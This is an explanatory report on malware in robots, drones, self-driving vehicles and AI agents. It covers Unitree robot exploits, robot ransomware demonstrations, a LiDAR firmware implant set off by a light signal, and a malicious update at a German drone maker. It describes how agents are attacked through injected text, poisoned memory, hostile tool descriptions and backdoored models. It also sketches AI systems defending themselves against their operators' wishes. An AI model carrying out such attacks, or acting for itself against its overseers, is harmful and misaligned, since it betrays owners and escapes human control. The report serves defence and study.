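# Malware attacks on autonomous systems and the barriers built around their sites

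## What it means to plant malicious code in an autonomous machine

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings, decides and acts without a person approving each step. Examples include robots, drones, self-driving vehicles and AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them act on computers. Planting malicious code in such a system means getting software into it that works against its owner, and usually keeping it there until it is useful to the attacker. Owners respond with barriers around their networks and the buildings where the machines and their software are made.

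ISO (2021), the international standards body, defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. Autonomy comes in degrees, and ISO requires a robot to have only "a degree of autonomy". Malware is software written to make a system act against its owner's interests. NIST, the US standards institute, includes firmware (the low-level software built into a device) in its glossary definition and requires intent. An accidental programming error that crashes a drone is therefore not malware, although an attacker may use the error to get in.

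An implant is malicious code that someone has placed in a system and that stays there. Its persistence is its ability to survive a restart, an update or a clean-up. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, lists replacing firmware and altering controller programs among the ways to achieve persistence. Some implants are much more persistent than others, as two in Cisco firewalls show. Firestarter, which CyberScoop described in April 2026, relaunches itself after an ordinary reboot and can remain on a device after the owner has patched the original vulnerability, but disconnecting the power removes it. RayInitiator, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre analysed, sits in the program that starts the operating system and survives both reboots and firmware upgrades.

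Both implants were on perimeter devices, so a barrier can itself be the infected machine. A perimeter is the boundary of a site or network where guards or machines check people, goods and data. A firewall is the part of the perimeter that checks data.

A rival actor is a state, company, criminal group or other AI system that gains from the target's failure. The term describes an interest and does not establish who carried out an attack. Nobody has publicly identified the people who disguised malware as an update from the German drone maker Quantum Systems, according to TechRadar's *Hackers try to plant malware into Ukraine-bound drones*.

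### The layers of a drone or robot

*Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) describes a typical drone as a flight controller in the air, a control system on the ground and a wireless link between the two. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) adds cloud servers to this list. Many ground robots have a similar arrangement, with legs or wheels instead of propellers.

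The lowest layer is the sensors, which include gyroscopes, accelerometers, satellite-navigation receivers, barometers and cameras. They supply data on the machine's position and surroundings, which the processor uses to drive the motors. An attacker who controls the sensor readings can steer the machine without altering its software.

The firmware links this hardware to the programs above it and carries out commands from the ground. Shrestha and colleagues judge that an attacker who gets a doctored version installed can take complete control of the aircraft. MITRE, in its catalogue for embedded systems, also notes that malicious firmware runs outside the operating system, sometimes on components with weaker integrity checks than the main system, and that a clean-up may miss it unless somebody already suspects it is there.

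The operating system sits above the firmware and provides the services every other program depends on, so full access to it gives an attacker control of nearly everything the machine can do. The control software runs on top of it, along with middleware that passes data between mission planning, flight control and the sensor modules. Code injected here can change a correct sensor reading before the flight controller uses it, or change the control algorithm itself. If the system keeps its flight paths and no-fly zones in a database, an attacker may not need new code. Shrestha and colleagues point out that editing the records can switch off a no-fly zone.

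The radio link carries commands to the machine and sends position, video and sensor data back. An intruder on the link can listen or insert commands, but loses that access when the connection ends, unless the link also accepts new software.

A ground station may be one operator's smartphone or a centre from which several people run a fleet. If malware crashes the station's control application, the operators can lose control of every aircraft it controls. Fully autonomous aircraft are also exposed to this attack, because people still plan the missions and manage the station, and an attacker can send those people a fraudulent email.

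The maker's cloud comes last. It can hold video, locations and pilots' identities, and sometimes offers remote control. *Hacking Embodied AI* (2026), a report by the security vendor Recorded Future, describes an exposed web interface for the Go1, a four-legged robot from the Chinese company Unitree. Without logging in, outsiders could locate these robots and watch the live cameras of any that were online. They could also take full control of robots whose owners had left the default password in place. The cloud often also hosts the update channel, the servers and checks through which a maker sends new software to machines in use.

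Malicious code in the firmware of one drone is hard to find and remove, but it is only in that drone. An attacker who gets into the ground station or the cloud can reach many machines at once, but is closer to the tools that defenders normally use.

### The layers of an AI agent

An AI agent, like a robot, has parts that an attacker can target separately. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, lists the language model, external tools and data sources, memory, and planning workflows.

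The model is a very large set of numbers fixed during training. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes attacks whose payload is in those numbers or in the training data and takes effect only when triggered. A successful attack of this kind puts a hidden behaviour in every copy of the model.

The model receives instructions from the developer and the user as text, and it receives retrieved documents, tool output and messages from other agents the same way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats each of these sources as a possible entry point for an attacker. Someone who inserts a sentence into any of them may control the agent's next action, which the agent performs with the permissions its owner gave it.

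An agent's memory holds what it keeps between sessions, so anyone who can write to it can influence everything the agent later retrieves. Chu describes a crafted document, found in a routine web search, that corrupts an agent's long-term memory and alters its behaviour weeks later in an unrelated session. The survey presents this as a production incident but describes it only in general terms, without a victim or a date, so it is better evidence that such an attack is possible than that it is common. No benchmark in the survey tests for such slow attacks.

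Tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter, a file system or a payment service let an agent turn text into action, and they extend an attacker's reach in the same way. A hostile tool can also look to the agent exactly like a legitimate one and extract sensitive data through instructions hidden in its description. The agent runs on a host computer, which has files, passwords and network connections. Ordinary malware works there as on any other computer, and an agent with permission to run code may install it.

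"Planting" malicious code has a slightly broader meaning for AI agents. A drone's software is mostly distinct from the data it processes, so a defender can at least look for changes to the software. In an agent, a sentence in a document can direct the system's behavior as a line of code would. A poisoned memory entry is in practice an implant, because it survives a restart and makes the system act against its owner, although it falls strictly outside NIST's definition, which refers to software and firmware.

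### Jamming, false signals and theft

News reports often call any attack on a drone a hack, which lumps together things that need different defences.

Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise. It can bring an aircraft down, but it doesn't change the software. Rout and Kumar rate radio jamming as simple to carry out, easy to detect and easy to recover from, and firmware tampering as harder on all three counts.

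False sensor signals deceive a machine whose software is working as designed. Civilian satellite-navigation signals are unencrypted, so a fake signal slightly stronger than the real one is enough to mislead a receiver. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the capture of an American RQ-170 surveillance drone to this method combined with jamming. Newer machines that interpret camera images with a language model can also be misled by text in those images. Recorded Future cites experiments in which text placed in the physical world, as it might be on a road sign, steered autonomous driving, drone landing and tracking without altering the software.

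Data can be stolen without an intrusion. If a drone sends its video unencrypted, anyone in range with a suitable receiver can record it.

Attackers combine these methods. A burst of jamming can break the pairing between a drone and its controller so that the attacker's controller can take over, and spyware is malware designed to steal information. But defences against one method do not work against the others. Code signing adds a cryptographic mark to software so that a machine can check who released it and that nobody has altered it since. This can stop a forged update but not a forged position signal.

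### What autonomy changes

Office computers have had malware for decades. Autonomy makes the same problem worse in a few specific ways.

Nobody may be watching when an autonomous machine misbehaves. A pilot with hands on the controls can feel an aircraft respond wrongly, but a supervisor of forty machines sees a row of status lights. Recorded Future recounts that researchers found Unitree's G1 humanoid sending sensor and status data to outside servers every 300 seconds without its operators' knowledge. This was the product's own behaviour, not an implant, so it is a fair test of what operators notice by themselves. AI agents are even harder to supervise. Chu argues that harm can arise from a series of individually permitted actions, in which case a supervisor who checked every step would still find nothing wrong.

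A maker normally ships the same software to every unit, so a flaw in one unit affects them all. A weakness in the Bluetooth and Wi-Fi set-up of Unitree's robots, which included cryptographic keys written permanently into the software, affected five models: the Go2, B2, G1, R1 and H1. Because the software is shared, even a suspected compromise can take a whole fleet out of service. The German armed forces temporarily grounded all their Quantum Systems drones over a malicious package that, TechRadar reports, never reached an aircraft.

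A software fault in an autonomous machine can become a physical act, as when a corrupted motor controller moves a heavy limb. Little actual harm of this kind has been recorded so far. The field case that Recorded Future offers as an early sign is a hacker who made Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners shout obscenities at their owners. The company calls a major incident within the next decade "almost certain", but it sells intelligence about this kind of threat, and its detailed account of a hijacked robot fleet in a munitions plant is invented. Researchers have already shown that the mechanism works by making other people's robots move.

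### What attackers want

Most attacks on autonomous systems serve one of four aims: spying, disabling, taking control or spreading.

A well-documented military case of spying dates from 2011, when a virus that recorded keystrokes infected the cockpits at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, from which American crews flew Predator and Reaper drones over Afghanistan and elsewhere. The virus spread on removable drives and, according to Shrestha and colleagues, remained despite repeated efforts to remove it. The drones kept flying, and an attacker whose aim is spying generally wants the machine to keep working, because a failure invites inspection.

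Disabling a machine takes less skill. Injected code that keeps a drone's processor busy will drain its battery early, and the operator may well mistake the attack for a battery fault.

Taking control means the machine carries out the attacker's commands instead of its owner's. Researchers did this to a Unitree humanoid in about a minute, bypassing its normal controller and triggering physical movements.

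An attacker may want malicious code to spread from one machine to the next. The Bluetooth flaw in the Unitree robots lets an infected robot attack others within radio range, and a demonstration in Shanghai indicated that even robots not in use at the time were exposed. Spreading is rarely an end in itself, and an attacker who achieves it can still pursue the other aims.

Of these examples, only the Creech virus occurred during actual operations. Researchers carried out the two robot takeovers, and Shrestha and colleagues describe the drained battery as a possibility.

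### Who defends whom

Talk of AI and defence runs together three situations that have little in common.

In the first case, people defend the laboratories, data centres and robot factories where others build or run autonomous systems. They use firewalls, locks, guards and background checks. The dangers include physical sabotage. RBC-Ukraine's *Хакеры проникли в сети Quantum Systems* (2026) notes that Estonia blames Russian intelligence for the August 2026 fire at the robot maker Milrem Robotics but has not published its evidence.

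In the second case, people hand part of the defence to AI systems, which search for intrusions and may respond to them. The owner still sets the goal and is responsible for the result. In its July guidance on agents in cyber defence, ASD (2026) recommends explicit limits on what such agents may plan and execute alone, monitoring while they work, and a way to stop them.

In the third case, AI systems defend themselves, or the sites they run on, against rivals for their own reasons rather than on an owner's orders. This case is known mainly from scenarios. An agent that blocks an intruder because its operator assigned it that job belongs to the second case, however independently it works. Placing it in the third would require evidence that it was protecting itself without such an assignment or against its operator's wishes.

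## How malicious code gets into robots, drones and vehicles

Researchers have put malicious code into robots and vehicles through wireless set-up functions, network or physical access, and a tampered component. Russian drone operators say that Ukraine also leaves it in drones that they later capture. Malicious code can also be delivered through updates. Militarnyi's *Cyberattack on Quantum Systems* (2026) reports that hackers tried this against the German drone maker by placing malware on its internal update server.

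### A shared key in Unitree's robots

A new Unitree robot has no Wi-Fi connection, so its owner sends it the network's name and password over Bluetooth. On 20 September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw, known as UniPwn, in this set-up function. It was the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine IEEE Spectrum knew of.

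IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes several mistakes that together let an attacker in. The robot expected encrypted set-up messages, but every unit used the same key, which Makris had published in July. Anyone with the key could pass the authorisation check. The robot also didn't check that a message contained only network details, so it would run code hidden in the message with root privileges, giving that code full control of the operating system.

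The researchers' published demonstration only restarts the robot. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could instead place an implant in the start-up routine, where it could send data out and block new firmware without the owner noticing. Blocking new firmware would prevent the manufacturer from fixing the robot with an update, the usual remedy.

The shared key also lets an infection pass from robot to robot without human help, and an attacker who fails against one unit can try the same flaw on another. Bluetooth has a short range, so the code would spread most easily where robots stand close together, as in a warehouse or laboratory.

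A separate key for each robot would have limited the damage from a stolen key to one machine. Requiring the owner to press a button before set-up would have kept out strangers who had the key, and stricter checking of the message would have stopped the robot from running their code. Recorded Future advises buyers to confirm that a robot has no hard-coded keys before they buy it. For robots already in use, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of the Spanish robot-security company Alias Robotics, recommended using an isolated Wi-Fi network and disabling Bluetooth. He added that owners would have to hack their own robots to secure them properly.

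Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped answering in July. Nine days after the disclosure, it announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Makris also said he had tried to warn the Nottinghamshire police in England, who were testing a Go2, and that they ignored him.

In August 2026, after Unitree had fixed earlier flaws, the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two new ways to gain root access to the company's G1 robot, following about three months of work. Paganini's *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026) reports that he combined weaknesses in the Bluetooth link, the phone app, Unitree's cloud and the robot's firmware, and showed how one compromised robot could attack others nearby. *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), an entry in the database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, classifies the Bluetooth flaw as missing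 authentication and lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected.

Unitree had already fixed part of this in July 2026 by making its cloud check that an account belonged to the robot's owner. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), that closed the path one customer could use to reach another's robot. But the outlet could not verify that any firmware release fixed the flaws in the robot itself. NIST's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the American vulnerability database, also describes a weakness that let outsiders alter Unitree's firmware updates in a way the robots would still accept.

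### What a compromised humanoid offers an intruder

*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) examined what a G1 sends out and what an intruder could do from inside one. The robot connected to outside servers within five seconds of starting and reconnected automatically after an interruption. Over ten minutes on 9 September 2025, the researchers captured the status reports it sent every five minutes, each about 4.5 kilobytes. The reports contained battery readings, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, a list of running services and the load on its computer.

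Recorded Future later wrote in a caption that the G1 also transmits audio and video, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues could not confirm this from their limited inspection. They found that the robot's microphones and cameras send unencrypted streams over the local network, where an intruder could record them, and that the robot has software for sending video to a cloud service. It could therefore be used to spy on a room, but these findings do not establish that Unitree or anyone else has done so.

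The researchers then installed CAI, an AI agent that Alias Robotics built to search for security weaknesses, on the robot's processor. CAI mapped the robot's connections, listed possible ways into Unitree's cloud and tried to log in. The server rejected an anonymous login. The researchers prepared a login with the robot's certificate but did not use it for ethical reasons. The experiment showed that a G1 can host an attacker's tools and offers a trusted position from which to use them, but the researchers did not break into another system.

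The study also warns that such a robot could attack machines inside an air-gapped facility, one with no network link to the outside. Nobody tested this, but it is plausible because a robot carries a computer and several radios into the facility. Owners can reduce the danger by segmenting their networks, which means dividing them into parts so that a break-in to one does not open the rest. Recorded Future recommends this, along with monitoring for data that robots send abroad.

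Unitree's security was poor by the standards of office computing, yet the researchers called it the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. Their comparison table lists the G1 as having no hard-coded secrets, which contradicts their main finding. They conclude that humanoids need AI-driven defences, which Alias Robotics develops. But separate keys and ordinary checks on incoming data would have fixed the flaws they found in the set-up function, without any AI.

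### Ransomware for humanoids and robot arms

Ransomware is malware that makes a system unusable until the victim pays. In 2018, the security company IOActive demonstrated it on NAO and Pepper, two humanoid robots that SoftBank sold. A year earlier, IOActive had examined more than a dozen robot models and found nearly 50 vulnerabilities. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) reports that the ransomware disrupted the robots' work and disabled the factory reset, so an owner could not wipe the machine to recover it. The company wanted to show that criminals could make money from a robot's downtime even if it held no valuable data.

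In 2019, Mayoral-Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues presented Akerbeltz in *Industrial robot ransomware*, calling it the first known ransomware for industrial robots. They built it to attack arms from Universal Robots, a leading maker of robots that work beside people. The attacker breaks in, moves through the network and takes control of the arm. The researchers wrote the malware both as an experiment and as a protest, and accused several manufacturers of excusing insecure designs by saying that open systems are easier to integrate.

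*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025), also by Mayoral-Vilches, explains that Akerbeltz encrypts and locks a UR3 arm, so the owner can't use it and loses the programs stored in it. An attacker could install it by hand or over a network, using flaws that had no fix. Universal Robots had not answered the group's vulnerability reports when Mayoral-Vilches wrote this account.

Both attacks were demonstrations, and no factory or shop lost a robot to them. Authenticating every connection and promptly fixing reported flaws would have made the break-ins harder. Owners would also have had little reason to pay the ransom if they had an offline copy of the robot's programs and a way to restore them that the malware could not disable.

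IOActive compared robot security in 2017 and 2026 and found that the weaknesses had hardly changed. It took part with Alias Robotics in a study of three consumer robots: a lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton that helps its wearer walk, and a window cleaner. Like the 2017 machines, they accepted connections without proper authentication, and the exoskeleton and window cleaner lacked adequate checks on new firmware. The testers found 38 vulnerabilities, 16 of them critical. The exoskeleton accepted motor commands without authentication from up to 70 metres away. The testers also reached the lawnmower maker's server from one lawnmower, found 267 connected robots and confirmed that they could command any of them.

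Manufacturers are not much more responsive than they were in 2017, when four of six companies answered IOActive and two of those four promised fixes that never came. Hypershell, which makes exoskeletons, replied that it was not pursuing vulnerability reports.

Attackers now need less expertise than they did in 2017. At that time a tester had to understand robot software and embedded computers, which IOActive regarded as a weak barrier. For the new study, the agent CAI received only the name of each product and access to it. CAI found the weaknesses and built the exploits, while people guided it and stepped in when a test reached a company's cloud.

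Tests on three consumer robots are not enough to prove IOActive's conclusion that the barrier "no longer exists". Experienced testers supervised the agent, and IOActive reports no trial in which novices used it. The robots also had such basic faults that a competent person might have found many of them quickly without AI. The study is better evidence that AI saves experts time. Both companies sell security services to robot makers and owners.

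### Malware inside a LiDAR sensor

An attacker can compromise a vehicle by tampering with one of its parts before assembly. A LiDAR sensor, for example, sends out laser pulses and times their echoes to build a three-dimensional map of its surroundings, called a point cloud. The sensor has its own computer and firmware, which the vehicle's manufacturer rarely inspects. In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) tested what malicious code in that firmware could do.

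Engineers at Ouster helped Hallyburton and Pajic modify the firmware of one of the company's sensors in a closed test environment, so the experiment begins with the malware already in place rather than with a supply-chain break-in. Hallyburton and Pajic argue that a real attacker could install it through a component supplier, a compromised update or the interfaces that technicians use for calibration and maintenance. Code signing might not prevent this. Some sensors don't check signatures, signatures often don't cover calibration data, and code that an attacker inserts before the maker signs the firmware gets a valid signature too.

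The malware stays inactive during normal operation, so ordinary tests miss it. To activate it, the attacker points a handheld emitter roughly towards the vehicle and sends a coded light signal lasting less than half a second. The sensor receives the signal among its usual echoes, and the malware detects the code. From then on, the malware alters the point cloud inside the sensor, before the vehicle's driving software receives it.

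Earlier attacks on LiDAR came entirely from outside the sensor. The attacker had to keep false laser pulses aimed precisely at it for as long as the deception lasted, which is difficult when the target is moving. In this attack, the light only carries a password that triggers the malicious code. The trigger worked at about 150 feet indoors, even when reflected off walls and ceilings, and at 300 feet (about 90 metres) outdoors. It also worked on a sensor mounted on a car passing at up to 35 miles per hour.

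The activation signal did not get through the window of a commercial building, and outdoor light occasionally triggered the malware by accident, which could reveal the implant in a real operation. Hallyburton and Pajic report that every activation trial ultimately succeeded, but they give no success rate per attempt.

The researchers then tested a deployed tactical autonomous vehicle with the same model of sensor. The vehicle follows satellite-navigation waypoints and uses LiDAR and cameras to stop for obstacles or steer around them. Its production driving software was unmodified. They demonstrated each of three effects once, from about 100 feet away, with safety operators supervising.

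Two of the outcomes were fail-safe, meaning that the vehicle ended up in a state that avoided a crash. When the malware put the sensor into an error state, the point cloud disappeared and the vehicle made an emergency stop. When it added false people to the point cloud, the vehicle tried to steer around them and eventually abandoned its mission. A military vehicle that an enemy can halt at will may still be in serious danger. The emergency stop also looked just like an ordinary sensor fault, so a mechanic would have no particular reason to search for malware.

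In the other outcome, called fail-dangerous, the vehicle continued as though nothing was wrong and caused harm. The malware removed a traffic barrel from the point cloud, and the vehicle hit the barrel. The vehicle's software made it stop when the whole point cloud was missing, but had no protection against data that arrived on time and in the right format with one object removed.

The vehicle's cameras were working normally and had not been tampered with, but they did not prevent the collision or the false obstacles. The driving software combined camera and LiDAR data but apparently relied much more on LiDAR to locate nearby objects. Hallyburton and Pajic inferred this from the vehicle's behaviour, without examining the software's internal decisions.

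Giving the cameras more weight would help only partly. When two sensors disagree, the software can detect that something is wrong but may not be able to identify which sensor is right. A rule that stopped the vehicle at every disagreement would have kept it from hitting the barrel, but would also have given the attacker another way to halt it.

Suspicious points are also difficult to filter out because the malware can make them look natural. In a separate test, a program trained to find people in LiDAR data detected the false person in 77 per cent of frames in a long recording. Its average confidence was 0.37, above its median of 0.21 for real people in the same recordings. The false points were within five per cent of the density of points from real pedestrians.

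Hallyburton and Pajic therefore put protecting the sensor itself first. They recommend a start-up check that accepts only signed firmware, and attestation, in which the sensor proves to the vehicle which code it is running. Attestation would expose firmware changed after approval but not malicious code already in the approved version, so manufacturers would also need to vet their suppliers and have independent auditors read the firmware.

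The study did not establish how hard it would be to get the implant into a sensor without the maker's help, which is probably the most difficult part of the attack. If someone succeeded, one compromised firmware image could reach an entire production run, and a single strong light signal could in principle activate the implants in many vehicles at once. The study also did not measure how well specific defences work.

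### Captured drones

In spring 2025, several news outlets reported that Ukraine was putting malware into its own drones to harm Russians who captured and reused them. Unlike in most attacks, the victims bring the malware in themselves when they carry the drone past their defences and connect it to a computer.

The reports describe three versions of the malware in captured drones. The first burns out the USB port of the computer to which the captor connects the drone. The second blocks the installation of new firmware, which makes the drone useless to the captor. The third stays hidden until the Russians fly the drone, then lets Ukrainians take control of it or reveals the operator's location. The first version may not be malware, since added electronics are more likely than software to burn out a port.

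The evidence that captured Ukrainian FPV drones carry malware is thin. dev.ua's *Russians complained that captured Ukrainian FPV drones contain computer viruses* traces the claim to a Telegram channel run by a Russian project that trains drone operators, and to pro-Ukrainian X users who follow such channels. Forbes then published an analysis by its defence correspondent Vikram Mittal. According to Euromaidan Press' summary, *Forbes*, the evidence consisted of a social media video and a Reddit post. Neither dev.ua nor Euromaidan Press cites an independent examination of an infected drone or confirmation from the Ukrainian military.

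Other outlets repeated the claim with more certainty. *Ukraine’s Trojan Horse Drones* (McNabb, 2025) presented the three versions as an established Ukrainian strategy. In October 2026, *Drones con inteligencia artificial, ciberataques y cucarachas cyborg*, from the Spanish broadcaster Telecinco, still repeated the basic story without giving a source. These accounts add no new evidence, so the repetition should not make anyone more confident in the claim.

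The story is still plausible. The Ukrainians control the drone's hardware and software before launch, so they would not have to hack it to install malware, and they have reason to stop the enemy from studying or reusing it. But they would also benefit from a false rumour that made Russian technicians afraid to connect captured drones. The Russian channel may also have mistaken faulty or booby-trapped electronics for malware.

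Any harm would probably be limited. Птушкина (2025) notes in *Украинские беспилотники заражают российские системы вредоносным ПО* that the reported malware mainly affects the drone or the one computer connected to it, not a whole network. The Russian channel told operators to inspect the USB connection with an analyser and to disable the computer's other ports. It is safer to examine a captured machine using a spare computer with no network connection, and to keep the machine's radios shielded.

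### The routes compared

| Route | Access needed | Persistence | Evidence | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless set-up (UniPwn) | Bluetooth range and the shared key | An implant in the start-up routine could block new firmware | Laboratory | A separate key for each robot |
| Network or physical access (NAO, Pepper, Universal Robots) | A connection to the robot or its network | The NAO and Pepper malware disabled the factory reset; Akerbeltz locks the arm | Laboratory | Authentication, prompt repairs and offline copies of programs |
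| Tampered component (LiDAR) | A supplier, update or maintenance interface beforehand, then a light signal | Remains in the sensor's firmware, inactive until triggered | Controlled tests, including one deployed vehicle; the maker helped install the malware | Integrity checks in the sensor and audits of suppliers |
| Capture (Ukrainian drones) | Possession of the drone before launch; the captor then connects or flies it | One reported version blocks new firmware and another survives its installation | Field reports without independent confirmation | Examination on an isolated computer |

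## Malicious software updates and the attack on a German drone maker

An attacker has to get near a robot to infect it over Bluetooth, and needs access to a supplier to tamper with a component. An attacker who controls the maker's update channel needs neither, because the machines download the malicious code themselves. People who poison the software packages that AI developers use exploit the same trust in the source of a download.

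Makers build their machines to accept whatever arrives through the update channel. An update has to replace system software, so it usually runs with high privileges, and firewalls let it through because it comes from an expected address. Owners can't simply refuse updates, because makers also use them to fix flaws that other attackers exploit.

The update channel also reaches every machine that runs the same software. Deleting a malicious file doesn't end the attack if the attacker still has access to the channel and can send another. But sending a malicious file to every customer makes detection more likely, because only one customer's security staff has to notice it.

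### The attack on Quantum Systems

Quantum Systems, a company based in Gilching near Munich, makes the Vector, a reconnaissance drone that takes off vertically. Ukraine has used it for years, and the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, fly it under the name Falke. Operators use ground software called QBase to plan missions, monitor flights and process the information the drone collects.

The German magazine Der Spiegel published the fullest account of the attack, which the Polish news site RMF24 summarised. Attackers broke into Quantum Systems' corporate network and placed a program disguised as a QBase update on its internal servers. The file then went out to the Bundeswehr's and other customers' servers, but not directly to the drones. Quantum Systems detected the incident in late October 2026, and the Bundeswehr temporarily grounded all its drones from the company.

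The public learned of the attack on 12 November, when the Financial Times reported it and Quantum Systems published a statement. A day later the drones were flying again, according to CNA's *Quantum Systems says grounded German military drones flying again after cyberattack*. The reports give no dates for the break-in or the start of the grounding, so it is unclear how long the attackers had access or how long the drones were out of service.

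### What the company has confirmed

In its statement, Quantum Systems confirmed it had found a "cybersecurity incident" in late October and said an internal investigation had uncovered an active attack by hostile actors. It said its own teams had contained the threat together with the authorities, and that its drones were safe to use. dpa-AFX's *Drohnenhersteller Quantum Systems meldet Cyberangriff* presents these statements separately from the Financial Times' report of the grounding, on which the defence ministry would not comment. On 13 November the company also confirmed the grounding, which it called a precaution, and said no other customer had grounded its drones.

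The company's statement did not explain how the attackers got in or what the malware could do, as the Russian trade site SecurityLab notes in *Хакеры посадили немецкие военные дроны на землю* (2026). The account of the fake update comes from unnamed sources. *FT*, a summary of the Financial Times report by the Ukrainian outlet Babel, cites two sources familiar with the situation, who said that Quantum Systems had told its customers about a malicious update file distributed through the QBase update server. Der Spiegel relied on security sources, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber.

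The two publications agree on the essentials, but they may have spoken to some of the same people. The Financial Times' account is stronger than ordinary hearsay because it describes a notice from the company, and any customer who received the notice could contradict that account. TechRadar goes further and writes that Quantum Systems has confirmed an attempt to put malicious software into its update system, but the published parts of the company's statement do not support that.

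Accounts also differ on how the file was discovered. According to RMF24's retelling of Der Spiegel's report, staff monitoring the customers' servers saw an update that nobody had planned. TechRadar credits security inspections. Both may be true, since an unplanned update could have prompted an inspection. The difference matters because an inspection that recognises malicious code could work again against another file, but if the only clue was the timing, an attacker could avoid detection next time by waiting for a scheduled release.

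Der Spiegel reports that Germany's military counterintelligence service (MAD), domestic intelligence agency (BfV) and federal cybersecurity authority (BSI) are investigating the incident. According to RBC-Ukraine, Quantum Systems has said only that it reported the incident to the relevant authorities, partly because regulations required it, and is working with them and outside experts.

None of them has publicly named a culprit. The company believes that attackers target firms like it for supporting Ukraine, but according to The Kyiv Independent's *Cyberattack hits German drone manufacturer supplying Ukraine in late October, company confirms*, the company did not say whether Russia was involved. Russia has an obvious motive, since Quantum Systems agreed to supply Ukraine with interceptor drones in October, the month of the discovery. German agencies had also been warning arms makers about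 sabotage for months. These are reasons to investigate Russia, but no investigator has published evidence linking it to the file.

In July 2026 another drone supplier, the Australian company CubePilot, warned customers that it had taken some of its systems offline after a security incident. CubePilot's guidance hardware goes to Ukraine. Cyber Daily's *Aussie unmanned systems firm CubePilot boss warns of ‘security incident’* (2026) reports no malicious update, and no public evidence connects the incident to the one at Quantum Systems.

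### Whether the attack failed

TechRadar reported in its headline that the attack failed, and the link to the company's statement includes the words "cyberattack defeated". The news agencies quote Quantum Systems as making the weaker claim that it contained the attack.

As far as anyone has reported, the attack failed against the aircraft. TechRadar writes that the malware never reached them, while SecurityLab says only that nobody has confirmed an infection on board. SecurityLab's wording is probably safer while the investigation continues.

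The attackers had more success on the ground, where they got into the maker's network and their file reached the servers of several customers. SecurityLab adds that nobody has disclosed how many recipients installed it or whether the attackers gained lasting access to any customer's network. An infected copy of QBase could help an enemy without affecting a drone, because flight plans show where a unit intends to look and the collected information shows what it has already found. No public evidence shows whether anyone stole such data.

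The attack also stopped flights and, according to the Financial Times' sources, kept Quantum Systems out of a recent military exercise. The Bundeswehr itself grounded the drones, but they were as unavailable for the exercise as if malware had disabled them. The attack took German drones out of service for a while, whether or not that was the attackers' aim, but nothing suggests that the attackers took control of them.

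Grounding the fleet was reasonable for the Bundeswehr, which was not at war and did not yet know what the file could do. According to the company, every other customer kept flying, which would include Ukraine, where a day without reconnaissance can lead to deaths. Nobody has reported any harm from those flights, so the Bundeswehr may have been more careful than it needed to be.

Outsiders cannot check Quantum Systems' assurance that the drones are safe, because the company based it on "the characteristics of the incident", which it has not described. When SecurityLab published its article on 15 November, there were no public indicators of compromise, which are the file fingerprints and network addresses that let an owner search a computer for a particular piece of malware. The company may have given these to its customers privately. It also sells to the Spanish and Dutch armed forces and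 to civilian organisations, and surveyors use a version of QBase with its Trinity Pro aircraft. SecurityLab found no reports of infected ground stations among these users.

### NotPetya

In June 2017, attackers used updates to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, to install malware now known as NotPetya. It resembled ransomware, but victims had no working way to recover their data, even if they paid. RMF24 reports that it infected computers in at least 65 countries and that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, was allegedly responsible. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military in 2018, and the White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

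Most of the victims outside Ukraine had no part in the conflict. Many were international companies, such as the Danish shipping group Maersk, with an office in Ukraine that used M.E.Doc for its taxes. Once NotPetya was on one computer, it spread through the company's network by itself, using stolen passwords and flaws in Windows. Nobody has said publicly whether the QBase file could spread in this way. Its known damage is far smaller than NotPetya's, perhaps because somebody noticed the file early or because its creators wanted a less noticeable attack.

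The security company ESET later found that at least three M.E.Doc updates in the months before the attack had contained a hidden back door. Customers installed them without noticing anything wrong, because the updates came from the usual source and the program kept working.

### Code signing

Code signing addresses this problem by letting a machine check the file itself instead of relying on where it came from. The maker keeps a private key secret and builds a mathematically linked public key into every machine.

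When an update is ready, the maker's signing system runs it through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. The system then uses the private key to compute a signature from the fingerprint and sends out the signature with the file. The machine computes the fingerprint again and uses the public key to check that the signature belongs to it. In symbols, if m is the update, H the hash function, sk the private key and pk the public key, the maker computes

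s = Sign(sk, H(m))

and the machine installs m only if Verify(pk, H(m), s) succeeds. Changing a single character of the update changes the fingerprint, and the check fails. An attacker cannot repair the signature without the private key.

A digital signature check would catch a forged file even on the maker's own update server, if the private key is kept elsewhere and every machine performs the check. But some makers keep the key on the same network as the update server, and some machines accept files that they should reject, as Unitree's robots did with altered firmware.

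Machines also need to reject older versions of their software. Otherwise an attacker can send out a genuine update from two years ago, which still has a valid signature but contains a flaw that the maker has since fixed.

A signature shows that someone with access to the key approved the file, but not that the file is harmless. In 2020, investigators discovered that intruders had added malicious code to Orion, a network-management program from the American company SolarWinds, while the company was building it. SolarWinds then signed the update as usual, so checking the signature would not have revealed the malicious code. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update.

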